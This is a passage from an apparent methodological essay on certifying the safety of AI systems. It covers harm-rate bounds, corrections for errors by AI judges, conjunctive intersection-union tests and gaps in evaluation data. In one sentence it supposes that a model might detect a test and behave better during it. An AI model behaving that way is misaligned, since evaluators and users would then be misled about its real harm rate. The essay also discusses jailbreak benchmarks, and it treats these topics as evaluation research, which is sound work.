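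*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. It reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

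This does not prove that the models gave no dangerous help. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut success by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the matching upper ends seem to be a coincidence). People with AI access also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of 22 monitored steps.

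Suppose a certificate had set the limit at a doubling of a novice's chance of success, the sort of factor that Anterola and colleagues suggest for biological misuse. Both intervals include a doubling, so the dimension would be unresolved. The intervals are two-sided, but one-sided upper bounds would still be above two, at roughly 2.2 and 2.4. The paper's abstract concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, but the main result supports this only if "substantially" means by a factor of more than 2.6.

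Hong and colleagues explain that they planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Small studies make this worse, in the developer's favor. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results* that researchers can nearly always get a non-significant result if their samples are small enough. Safety benchmarks are small in this sense. In Kaur's simulations, a comparison of two models on 520 prompts each has a 22.6% chance of detecting that one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%. At those rates, a developer whose new model fails twice as often as its old one could report "no significant increase" more than three times out of four. Requiring an upper bound on the failure rate reverses the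 incentive, because a tester who runs fewer trials gets a higher bound and is less likely to pass.

Medical trials address this problem with the *non-inferiority test*, which reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the new treatment is worse than the old one by at least a set margin. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* explains that researchers may reject this assumption only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference lies below the margin. An inconclusive trial therefore counts as a failure to show safety. The support agent's single-group tests work the same way, with the limit t_k as the margin.

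In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration applied the idea to harm by requiring makers of new diabetes drugs to compare heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in treated and control patients. *Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes the rule, under which the agency would consider approval only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company had to run another safety trial after the drug went on sale. A drug with an estimated ratio of 1 could still fail if its trials were too small.

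AI researchers have begun to borrow the method. *SafeStart* (2026), a preprint, describes a technique that saves computing by running models with fewer of their internal components, and tests whether they stay as safe as the originals. Under the analysis plan, which was fixed in advance, the technique passes if the upper end of a 90% interval for the increase in unsafe replies is below three percentage points.

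A margin can be a ratio or a difference, and the choice can decide the result. For the biology trial, a rough calculation puts the one-sided upper bound at about five extra successes per hundred novices. The models would have passed if the margin were ten extra successes per hundred, but not if it were a doubling of the success rate. Researchers should choose the margin before seeing the data. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, they would need about 365 people in each group, assuming AI made no difference and 6.6% of novices succeeded with or without it. Hong and colleagues had 76 and 77, and they call theirs the largest trial of its kind.

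### Independent trials

All these bounds assume that trials are independent and have the same chance of failure. *CORE-RL* (2026), a preprint on testing automated control policies, lists this as the condition for the exact binomial guarantee and resets its simulator before every episode to satisfy it. Test conversations for a chatbot rarely meet this condition, because testers tend to write a few scripts and then vary the wording.

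Suppose the 500 privacy conversations were 25 variations on each of 20 scripts, and outcomes within a script had a modest correlation of 0.1. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4, which leaves an effective sample of 147 and a bound of about 2.0%. Kaur warns that this correction is only a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between scripts. That model gives a bound of about 1.2%. Under either calculation, the bound no longer meets the privacy limit of 1%.

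In an extreme case, a test with millions of runs may provide only 20 trials for estimating an error rate. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, simulated 3,456,000 episodes to evaluate a method for finding faulty components in an AI-controlled system. To estimate how often the method would flag a healthy component, they counted components rather than episodes. It flagged none of 20, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on that rate, below the 20% limit they had set beforehand. Counting each component separately under each operating condition would have given 0 of 54 and a bound of 5.4%, but they treat that figure as only descriptive.

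The tester must also fix the number of trials in advance and report all of them. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If the tester ran ten such batches and published only the best, the chance of publishing a batch with no failures would be about 40%.

### A representative sample

A bound on the harm rate applies only to conversations like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that real users had asked chatbots. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. Kaur notes that the comparison covers only ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks. But without some reason to think the test resembles real use, a clean result does not limit how high the harm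 rate in use could be. Even if the prompts matched perfectly, the bound would not carry over to real use if the model detected the test and behaved better during it.

Use can also differ from the test because an attacker can try repeatedly. At a leak rate of 0.60% per conversation, an attacker who opened 100 independent conversations would have a 45% chance of at least one leak.

For tasks with several steps, the risk also depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalyse a published test of two early Gemini models on a four-step task, in which each model failed all ten tries at every step. They ask how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back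 to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that an agent in real use is no more likely to succeed at a step than it was in the test, and the researchers stress that such a test cannot check this.

### A reliable judge

AI models, or less often people, decide which replies count as failures, and both make mistakes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated judges against 600 human labels. The judges missed 23.6% of the real failures overall and 33% of those in biology, and they wrongly flagged 2.3% of acceptable replies. The labelers were experts in attacking models rather than in biology or chemistry, so their labels are probably imperfect too.

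Suppose the retailer's testing firm counts unauthorised refunds from the server's records but uses an AI judge to detect privacy leaks and discriminatory treatment. Staff check everything the judge flags, which removes false alarms but doesn't recover the failures it missed. If the true failure rate is p and the judge catches a share s of real failures, confirmed failures occur at a rate of s × p, so the firm has to divide its upper bound by s. With s = 80%, the privacy bound rises from 0.60% to 0.75%, still within the limit of 1%. The bound for discriminatory treatment rises from 4.5% to 5.6%, above its limit of 5%, so the result for that dimension changes from met to unresolved.

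The judge's 80% catch rate is also an estimate. Suppose the judge caught 40 of 50 known failures. The exact binomial formula can bound this rate too, and *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies it to the share of attacks that a judge misses. A cautious tester can split the 5% risk of error evenly between the judge and the agent, which gives each bound 97.5% confidence. At that level, the judge might catch as few as 66% of failures, and the uncorrected privacy bound is 0.74%. Dividing 0.74% by 66% gives a corrected bound of 1.1%, so the privacy limit is now unresolved as well. If the firm doubled the test to 1,000 conversations and still found no leaks, the corrected bound would fall to about 0.56%.

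Where nobody checks the flags, false alarms need correcting too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening. If f is the share of acceptable replies that the judge wrongly flags, then

true failure rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. The correction works well when s is high and f is low, but as s and f get closer, the denominator shrinks and the correction magnifies small errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites an earlier result that the variance grows with the inverse square of that denominator.

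The judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests resistance to deliberate attacks, missed 16.4% of hazardous replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. They would flag about 37.9% of the replies from a perfectly safe system and 38.4% of those from a system that fails 1% of the time. In a test of 500 replies, chance moves the flagged rate by about two points in either direction, so the test could not distinguish the two systems. MLCommons accepts that these rates are not precise and grades systems against a fixed reference under the same judges, which cancels some of the error. A certificate with an absolute limit of 1% would need a better judge, or people to read the transcripts.

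## Combining the dimensions into one verdict

The retailer's support agent has results on four dimensions, and the buyer wants one answer. The agent avoided failure in 100% of the privacy trials, 99.8% of the trials for unauthorised actions, 100% of the crisis trials and 98% of the discrimination trials. Averaging these is the quickest way to get a single figure, but the average, 99.45%, doesn't show that the crisis dimension is still unresolved or that the firm never tested for manipulation.

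### Four ways to combine

A *weighted average* multiplies each dimension's score by a weight and adds the results. A *geometric mean* multiplies the K scores together and takes the K-th root, so one very low score lowers the result more, and any zero makes the result zero. A *worst-dimension rule* uses only the lowest score. A *conjunctive test* compares each dimension with its own limit and passes the system only if every dimension passes.

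Two hypothetical agents have scores from 0 to 100 on four dimensions, where higher is safer and the pass mark on each is 70.

| Rule | Agent A (100, 100, 100, 40) | Agent B (75, 75, 75, 75) | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 85 | 75 | A |
| Geometric mean | 79.5 | 75 | A |
| Worst dimension | 40 | 75 | B |
| Conjunctive test | fail | pass | B |

Agent A does better on both means, even though it falls far short on one dimension. Both means are compensatory, meaning that a good result on one dimension can offset a bad one on another.

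The worst-dimension rule avoids this but needs a common scale, and it is hard to say whether a 40 for privacy is worse than a 45 for help with weapons. In a conjunctive test, each dimension can keep its own unit. Dividing each upper bound by its limit then gives a common scale, because the system passes exactly when the largest ratio is at most 1. Before any correction for the judge's mistakes, the support agent's ratios are 0.60 for privacy, 0.95 for unauthorised actions, 0.90 for discrimination and 6.0 for crisis replies, so the crisis dimension alone is enough to prevent certification.

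### How an average hides a failure

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a preprint without experiments about software that reads invoices and bank statements, calls the problem *compensatory masking* and proves that every weighted average has it. Let the score be

S = w_1 q_1 + w_2 q_2 + … + w_K q_K

with at least two dimensions, positive weights that add up to 1, and each q_k between 0 and 1. Pick any dimension j as the critical one. Let system A score 0 on j and 1 on everything else, so that S(A) = 1 − w_j. Let system B score b on every dimension, where b is above 0 but below 1 − w_j, so that S(B) = b. System A then ranks higher, although it has the worst possible result on the critical dimension and B does not.

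Choosing better weights does not help much. A larger w_j leaves less room for masking on dimension j, but the weights must sum to 1. With ten dimensions, at least one has a weight of 0.1 or less, which leaves as much room for masking as privacy's weight does in *No-Harm-Jury*.

This proof does not apply to the geometric mean, because a zero on the critical dimension would make A's total zero. But the same problem occurs if A scores slightly above zero. If A scores ε on dimension j and 1 on every other dimension, its geometric mean is ε raised to the power w_j, which is larger than ε. Any system B that scores between ε and this mean on every dimension does better than A on j but still ranks below A.

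One published ranking shows a mild case of an average masking a low score. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that grades 18 models on 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks. The items fall under the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, and higher scores are safer. In the preprint's snapshot of results by company, the overall score matches the plain average of the four risk scores. The developer xAI scores 59.6 overall and Z.ai 59.3. Both score lowest on harmful manipulation, where xAI has 41.4 and Z.ai 48.1, so ranking companies by their lowest score would put Z.ai ahead of xAI.

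The pipeline puts each item to a model in four reworded forms and in a simulated work scenario. The dashboard's "worst-case" setting takes the model's lowest score on each item and averages these minimums over all the items, which lowers the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points. The drop is a useful warning that a harmless answer may depend on the wording of the request. But a model can still offset bad results on cyber offence with good ones on manipulation, because the setting averages across the four risks instead of taking the worst one.

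Part of the drop may also be due to chance. If a model answers safely 80% of the time, independently in each of five conditions, its average score is 80, but it answers safely in all five on only 33% of items. Its worst-case score is therefore 33, even though no wording is harder than another. A human checker also judged that 83% of a sample of altered items kept the original harm, so some of the altered items may have tested a different one.

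Emmerson and colleagues also use a geometric mean, though it combines safety with capability instead of combining harms. If s is the safety score, c a general capability score and w a weight that the user sets, the displayed score is

s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

At w = 0.5, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 56.6, and so does a model with a safety score of 40 and a capability score of 20. The combined score is therefore a poor basis for a certificate, because a developer could offset unsafe behaviour by making the model worse at everything else. Giving weak models some credit is reasonable, since they can do less damage. Of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 felt they knew what the score meant, but only 10 felt they knew what it does not represent.

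### The intersection-union test

A conjunctive test does not need the Bonferroni correction, which statisticians often use when they run multiple tests. Each dimension's test has a 5% chance of passing a system that exceeds the limit, and the correction would divide that 5% by the number of tests. It can look necessary because ten tests seem to offer ten chances to pass a system by mistake.

In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (a 1980 report, published as a journal article in 1982), Berger considers a buyer who must accept or reject a product based on a sample. The example is upholstery fabric, for which an American standard sets nine requirements, including strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. Berger's procedure tests each requirement separately at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests. Berger was surprised not to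 find such a simple procedure in the quality-control literature.

Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. The hypothesis to reject is that at least one of the K dimensions exceeds its limit, which is a union of K conditions. The system gets a certificate only if it passes the intersection of the tests, meaning all K of them.

The proof takes three lines. Suppose a certificate for this system would be false. Then at least one dimension, call it j, has p_j > t_j. The firm issues the certificate only if all K tests pass, which requires test j to pass, so

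P(certificate issued) ≤ P(test j passes) ≤ 0.05

The proof holds however the tests are related, so they may share prompts, judges or a simulator as long as each is valid by itself. Adding dimensions never makes it easier for an unsafe system to pass.

The true figure is also close to 5% in the worst case. Berger shows that the buyer's risk is highest when the product just misses one requirement and is excellent on all the others. If a system were just over the limit on two dimensions with independent tests, both tests would pass it only 0.25% of the time.

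Drug regulation relies on the same reasoning. When a trial requires a drug to show a benefit on every one of several main outcomes, the US drug regulator, the FDA, groups it with cases that do not inflate the error rate or that need no statistical adjustment. Berger and Hsu's *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* applies the idea to the trials behind most generic drug approvals, where a company has to show that its copy is practically equivalent to the original.

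Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) apply the test to AI releases in their preprint, *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. They ask when a company may replace a model with a newer one without reducing performance on any "slice", such as a language or a customer group. In one set of simulations, with 512 test examples per slice and 20,000 repetitions, the new model slightly exceeded the permitted loss on one slice.

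| Release rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless a test detects harm, with Bonferroni correction | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Intersection-union test at 5% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Intersection-union test with Bonferroni correction | 2.9% | 0.26% | 0.05% |

Each percentage is the share of runs in which the rule released the harmful model. Under the rule that releases a model unless it detects harm, a correction lets more harmful models through, because each slice then needs stronger evidence of harm to block the release. Adding the same correction to the intersection-union test pushes false releases far below the 5% target, but it also blocks more good models.

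### What safe systems pay

A test's *power* is the probability that it passes a system that is within the limit. With ten independent tests at 90% power, a safe system passes all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. For it to pass all ten 90% of the time, each test needs a power of 0.9^(1/10), or about 99%. If a system that passes one test tends to pass the others, the 35% could rise as high as 90%.

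A safe agent is more likely to be certified if each test has more trials. Suppose an agent has a true harm rate of 0.2% on each of ten dimensions, and the limit is 1% on each. A test with 773 trials that allows three failures has about 93% power, so the agent passes all ten tests and is certified 48% of the time. With 70% more trials (1,312) and seven allowed failures, the power is above 99%, and the agent is certified about 95% of the time.

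A cleverer way of combining the tests probably would not pass more good products without raising the buyer's risk. Berger uses an older theorem by the statistician Erich Lehmann to show that, under certain conditions, no other test in a broad class does. Zhang and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they applied their procedure to real models that recognize handwritten digits. The procedure kept the old model in every run because there were too few test data to certify any replacement.

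*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026), a preprint of theoretical calculations, proves that when models must pass every test, the share of good models that qualify tends to zero as the number of tests grows. In the main example, each test wrongly fails 5% of good models and wrongly passes 30% of bad ones, and there are 100 bad models for every good one. If the tests are independent and a model must pass all 20, only 36% of good models qualify. Requiring at least 15 passes out of 20 lets nearly all good models qualify, and more than 99% of the models that qualify are good.

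All of Pollanen's tests measure the same requirement, so that result doesn't justify letting a system fail a few dimensions. Pollanen says that mandatory requirements belong in separate checks, all of which the system must pass. The retailer's firm could run several privacy tests and let the agent fail one, provided the combined privacy test still passes an unsafe agent at most 5% of the time. But the firm could not use a good privacy result to make up for a bad crisis result.

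Correlation also makes repeated tests of one requirement less useful, because similar tests tend to miss the same flaws. In Pollanen's example, a model is cleared only if it passes every test. With independent tests, it takes eight before 99% of the cleared models are good, and 66% of good models pass. If the underlying scores have a correlation of 0.5, reaching the same 99% takes 5,182 tests, and fewer than 10% of good models pass.

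### Ten dimensions at 95% each

Suppose that, after testing, an evaluator believes each of ten dimensions is 95% likely to be within its limit. If the dimensions are independent, the probability that all ten are within their limits is 0.95^10, or about 60%. This seems to contradict Berger's proof that the risk of false certification is at most 5%, even without correcting for multiple tests.

Berger's 5% is the chance that an unsafe system gets a certificate, while the evaluator's 40% is the chance that a system with this evidence is unsafe. The 40% depends on how common unsafe systems are.

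Imagine that 100 vendors apply and only 10 of their systems are within all ten limits. With 90% power on each of ten independent tests, three or four of the safe systems pass. Up to 5% of the other 90 also pass, which is four or five. More than half of the certificates could then be false, although the firm has kept its promise about the 5%. If the firm tested enough to pass 90% of the safe systems, nine of them would get certificates and the false share would drop to a third at most. Low power therefore hurts buyers as well as vendors. (These shares are ceilings, because systems well above a limit pass much less often than 5% of the time.)

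The 60% itself depends on independence, which few evaluators could defend. Without any assumption about how the dimensions are related, the ten 5% doubts can add up to 50% at most, so

1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 ≤ P(all ten within their limits) ≤ 0.95

The lower end applies if at most one limit could be broken. The upper end applies if the system would break either all ten limits or none, for example because a single hidden flaw would break them all.

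Studying the dimensions in pairs only narrows the range of possible values for the joint risk. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), a preprint on agents built from several components, points out that with three or more components, the individual and pairwise probabilities don't determine the joint risk. For example, if three dimensions each have a 50% chance of being safe, and each pair has a 25% chance of being safe together, the chance that all three are safe could still be anywhere from zero to 25%.

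To be 95% sure of the whole certificate, whatever the dependence between dimensions, an evaluator needs to be 99.5% sure of each of the ten. Assuming independence lowers that requirement only to 99.49%. Clearing each limit by a good margin helps far more. Suppose the limit on each dimension is a 1% harm rate, and the evaluator starts out regarding every possible rate as equally likely. After 299 clean trials on each dimension, the evaluator is 95% sure of each one and, if the dimensions are independent, 60% sure of the whole certificate. After 500 clean trials on each, these figures rise to 99.3% and 94%.

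### When the 5% needs dividing

Berger's proof covers one fixed system and one yes-or-no verdict. Suppose instead that a developer submits 20 configurations, all unsafe, and ships whichever one passes. If each has a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 harmful candidates. Without a correction, the search ended in a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

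The permitted error is divided by the number of configurations, regardless of how many dimensions each one has to pass. *CIVeX* (2026), a preprint about checking AI agents' actions before they take effect, makes the same distinction for its tests. No correction is needed if every safety condition must hold before the agent acts, but if any one of K conditions is enough, each test is allowed only 1/K of the permitted error.

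A developer can avoid the correction by choosing a configuration on one set of data and certifying only that configuration on fresh data. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a developer may test several candidates at the full 5% in an order fixed beforehand, as long as testing stops at the first failure. A developer who repairs and resubmits a failed candidate needs new data or a retesting plan made in advance.

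Separate claims need a correction too. "The agent is within the limit for every customer group" is one conjunctive claim, which the intersection-union test covers. A list of the groups for which the agent passed is several claims, each of which could be false. The same problem arises if a certifier drops the failed dimensions and certifies the rest. A system just over the limit on all ten dimensions would have about a 40% chance of passing at least one independent test, and so of getting a narrower certificate that is false. It also arises if a certifier publishes ten upper bounds, since, as Lonkar warns, separate 95% bounds do not give a 95% guarantee that all of them hold.

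Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, a preprint on medical images, show how expensive these corrections can be. They start with an AI classifier and build many *policies*, which are rules for turning its output into an action such as routine follow-up or urgent referral. Each policy has to meet two requirements. Its set of possible diagnoses must include the right one at least 95% of the time, and it must rarely choose a harmful action for a severe case. With M policies and G patient groups, counting all severe cases together as one of the groups, there are M(1 + G) tests, and each gets an error allowance of

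η = 0.05 / [M(1 + G)]

A policy that passes both overall tests gets a certificate. If no policy passes, Li and Yu report the best available one and label its results as descriptive only. They judge the claim for each patient group separately and refuse it if the evidence is insufficient.

A 1% limit on harm normally requires 299 error-free cases. On chest X-rays, where taking no action on a severe case counts as harmful, the requirement rises to 459 error-free severe cases when one policy faces all five tests, and to 1,233 for the full family of policies. Li and Yu had 366 severe cases. None of their three datasets supported a certificate at 1%, but two did at 5%.

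On the skin-lesion data, with a 5% limit, the selected policy earned an overall certificate and a separate one for melanoma, based on 302 cases with an upper bound of 4.88%. The policy made no errors in 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a rarer cancer in these data, but Li and Yu refused to certify it for that group because the corrected upper bound was 21.6%. Even without the correction, the bound would be 6.9%, still above the limit. Without the separate group claims, a reader could easily assume that the overall certificate covered both cancers equally well.

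### The EU rule as a working example

The significant-harm rule in the EU's sustainable-finance taxonomy is a conjunctive test written into law. A dam that ruins a river's wildlife fails it, even if the dam cuts carbon emissions. *Unlocking Sustainability Compliance* (2024), a study of whether software could check companies' compliance, explains that an activity qualifies as sustainable only if it avoids significant harm, contributes substantially to at least one of the six environmental objectives, and meets minimum safeguards on human rights and labour. Screening criteria define substantial contribution and significant harm for around 80 types of activity.

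Banks have found the rule hard to use. Oliver Wyman's *Making The EU’s Do No Significant Harm Rule User Friendly* summarises a survey of 18 large European financial institutions and 19 interviews. The banks described the taxonomy as complex, ambiguous and data-intensive, and most had yet to use it to guide their lending strategy. They often lacked the expertise for the harm assessment or the necessary data about their borrowers. The lack of numerical minimum thresholds also discouraged them from claiming that an activity complied. Oliver Wyman produced the report with the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents banks and so has reason to favour simpler rules, but the complaints are mostly about vague limits and missing data rather than about having to pass on every objective. An AI certificate with the same gaps would probably go unused too, even for systems that deserve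 it.

Precise limits would not end every dispute, as the argument over nuclear power shows. Bernstein, Franssen and colleagues (2022) report in *The European Commission’s Green Deal is an opportunity to rethink harmful practices* that the Commission's own research centre found that nuclear fission met the no-harm requirement. Three German federal bodies replied that the assessment had defined environmental impact too narrowly, leaving out issues such as future generations, the spread of nuclear weapons and uranium mining. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that experts cannot settle by calculation alone which harms are significant, for whom and over what period, and that the people affected should take part in the decision. Their criticism applies to any way of combining results, since even with a weighted average someone must decide what belongs under each heading.

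### Benefits

The most natural complaint about a conjunctive test is that it ignores benefits. A medical assistant that spots cancers that doctors miss would fail for leaking data in 1.1% of conversations when the limit is 1%, while an agent that helps nobody could pass.

On the chest X-rays, Li and Yu's method cut harmful actions on severe cases from 4.68% to 0.54%. But the average penalty across all decisions, on a scale that clinicians helped to set, tripled from 0.391 to 1.181, mainly because a more cautious policy orders more than many patients need. Li and Yu also added an option to refer the patient, which they counted as harmless. When they set the penalty for referral low enough, the policy referred every patient.

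Lonkar requires systems to pass on every critical dimension before a weighted score may rank them. Similarly, Li and Yu choose the policy with the lowest cost among those that qualify for a certificate. A certifier can also make usefulness a requirement, as the EU taxonomy does by requiring a substantial contribution. Or it can count harm by omission as a dimension, so that an agent that turns everyone away fails.

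The medical assistant, with its 1.1% leak rate, still fails certification. Anyone who thinks its benefits justify the extra leaks has to argue for a higher privacy limit before the test, when patients can see the proposal and object. With a weighted average, whoever picks the weights makes the same trade, but patients may never learn how many leaks the designers accepted in exchange for better diagnoses. A hospital can also use the assistant without a certificate, knowing which limit it exceeds and by how much.

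## Why evaluation data are missing

A conjunctive test requires a result on every dimension, and the retailer's firm has none for manipulation because it never tested for it. Other certificates have gaps because a developer withheld a bad result or a script lost a file. The table shows the same blank in each case, but a buyer has much more reason to worry about a withheld result than about a lost file.

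### No suitable test

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, looked for gaps in the tests that developers commonly use. They took 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks and had an AI model label each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tests. The labels came from the EU's Code of Practice, which lists 13 capabilities and nine "propensities", or behavioural tendencies, as possible sources of systemic risk. On 597 questions that researchers had labelled by hand, the model agreed with them fairly well. (Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.)

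Five of the 22 categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict with other AI systems. Autonomy had five questions, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats had 17, and offensive hacking had 31. More than 100,000 questions counted as tests of hallucination, mostly because a wrong answer to an exam question is a false statement under the labelling scheme.

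Only 642 of all the questions, or 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. Prandi and colleagues put the coverage of harmful manipulation at 88.2%, but they get that figure by adding up five categories, including hallucination and discriminatory bias, and counting a question twice if it falls in two of them. Loss of control accounts for 0.4% of the questions, and even that overstates its coverage. Of those 844 questions, 813 concern misalignment with human intent, and most of the 813 test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

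These counts don't prove that nobody has a suitable test. For example, the six benchmarks don't include SecureBio, a biosecurity test that Prandi and colleagues list among those OpenAI and Anthropic use. A year later, Emmerson and colleagues found public benchmarks for all four of the Code's systemic risks, though they warn that coverage is uneven and that some harms may not be covered. A certifier who finds no test among the popular benchmarks should therefore search further before concluding that none exists.

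The academic literature is also uneven. About 90% of the 791 measures that Rismani and colleagues collected concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The rest concern seven other principles, including non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm. The main search ended in August 2023, so the count mostly leaves out newer tests of language models.

### Halted and outgrown tests

Sometimes a good test exists but nobody is running it. For example, Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations from 23 July 2026. A system released to customers during such a pause would have no new external result on cyber misuse, and an older result would cover only the configuration tested at the time.

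Changing a model also creates gaps in its evaluation data. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard "Safety Card" for models that anyone can download. Anyone who fine-tunes such a model has to test it again, and until they do, the new version has no evaluation data on any dimension.

A test can also become too easy. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person 16 hours or more. If an agent completed all five, the upper bound on its failure rate for similar tasks would still be 45%, and the result would provide little evidence about tasks that take a month.

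A certificate might require that an agent be unable to carry out a month-long cyberattack by itself. An agent that fails most one-hour tasks almost certainly meets this requirement. But if an agent completes nearly every task in the suite, there is no usable result for this dimension. This kind of gap therefore affects the most capable systems, which are also the most likely to violate the requirement.

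### Unpublished results

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents. It found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields (56%), and only four agents had agent-specific safety evaluations. Nearly all of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The developers of those models publish safety tests, but the tests don't cover the agent as configured. A blank field in the index could mean either that the developer never ran a test or that it ran one and kept the result private.

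Companies also seem to have become less willing to report on themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, covers nine companies that were also in the 2024 edition. All nine prepared their own reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. Some details also disappeared. Amazon had labelled each of its Titan models with a version number, but it does not publicly disclose how it versions its Nova models. Without a version number, a buyer may not be able to tell whether a published result applies to the model they are using.

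The proposed Safety Card has a field for anything "not evaluated or insufficiently tested". This field would make gaps easier to see, but it combines untested dimensions with insufficiently tested ones and doesn't require a reason for either.

### Results lost during the assessment

In the preprint *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) train a language model to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. When they audited their records, they found that 112 files of refusal scores were missing for one benchmark of harmful requests and 109 for each of two others. Their script averages whichever benchmark scores it finds. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests on two benchmarks and 30% on the third. Its average is 70%, but if the third score is missing, the script gives 90%. To avoid this, they omit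 any result that depends on the average if a required score is missing.

The software also counts a model's reply as a non-refusal when the AI judge's output lacks the expected wording. It keeps no record of the problem, so nobody can later tell the missing score from a real one.

Assessors can also miss evidence by reading the wrong files. In *AgentStripes* (2026), a preprint by Naik, Poudel and colleagues, AI judges rate the public code of 30 AI agents on 40 capabilities, such as a limit on how long the agent can run. The ratings determine each agent's maturity level, though nobody has validated these levels yet. Three judges read a selection of each agent's files, up to 90,000 characters, and abstain if the evidence could be in a file they haven't seen. A capability gets a rating only if at least two judges supply an acceptable one. Under these rules, 225 of the 1,200 possible ratings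 (18.8%) were missing.

Some of the capabilities are gates, which an agent must pass to reach a higher level. Naik and colleagues investigated all 22 missing gate ratings and found that, in every case, the material the judges needed was in the agent's release but not in the selection they read. In 19 cases it was a code or data file, and in three it was part of the README file beyond a 6,000-character cut-off.

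Missing evidence left the levels of 12 agents undetermined. Treating every gap as a failure would put nine of them at the lowest level, although no agent was rated zero on any of the basic requirements. The choice of files affected the results more than the choice of judges did. When a new panel read the same files, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. In a comparison where the files also changed for most agents, 11 of 22 levels stayed the same.

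### When a dimension does not apply

Another 11 of the 1,200 ratings are blank because the capability does not apply. An agent that never runs code, for example, doesn't need an isolated environment to run it in. A dimension marked as not applicable drops out of the conjunctive test, so the marking needs the documented justification that Srivastava requires.

Naik and colleagues found a related mistake in their own rules. The rules gave an "adequate" rating for controlling consequential actions to an agent that couldn't take any, so the agent got credit for a safeguard it didn't have. The next version of the method will mark that capability as not applicable.

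The retailer's agent sells nothing, but it handles refunds and could pressure a customer into giving one up. The retailer might still argue that manipulation does not apply to the agent. To accept this, the testing firm would have to show that the agent has no opportunity to pressure customers in this way or do anything similar. The firm would also have to review that justification if the retailer later let the agent recommend products.

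### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what the gaps depend on, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Data are *missing completely at random* if the gaps are unrelated to the results or to anything else about the cases. For example, a disk error might delete a random tenth of the transcripts. The remaining transcripts are a smaller but still fair sample.

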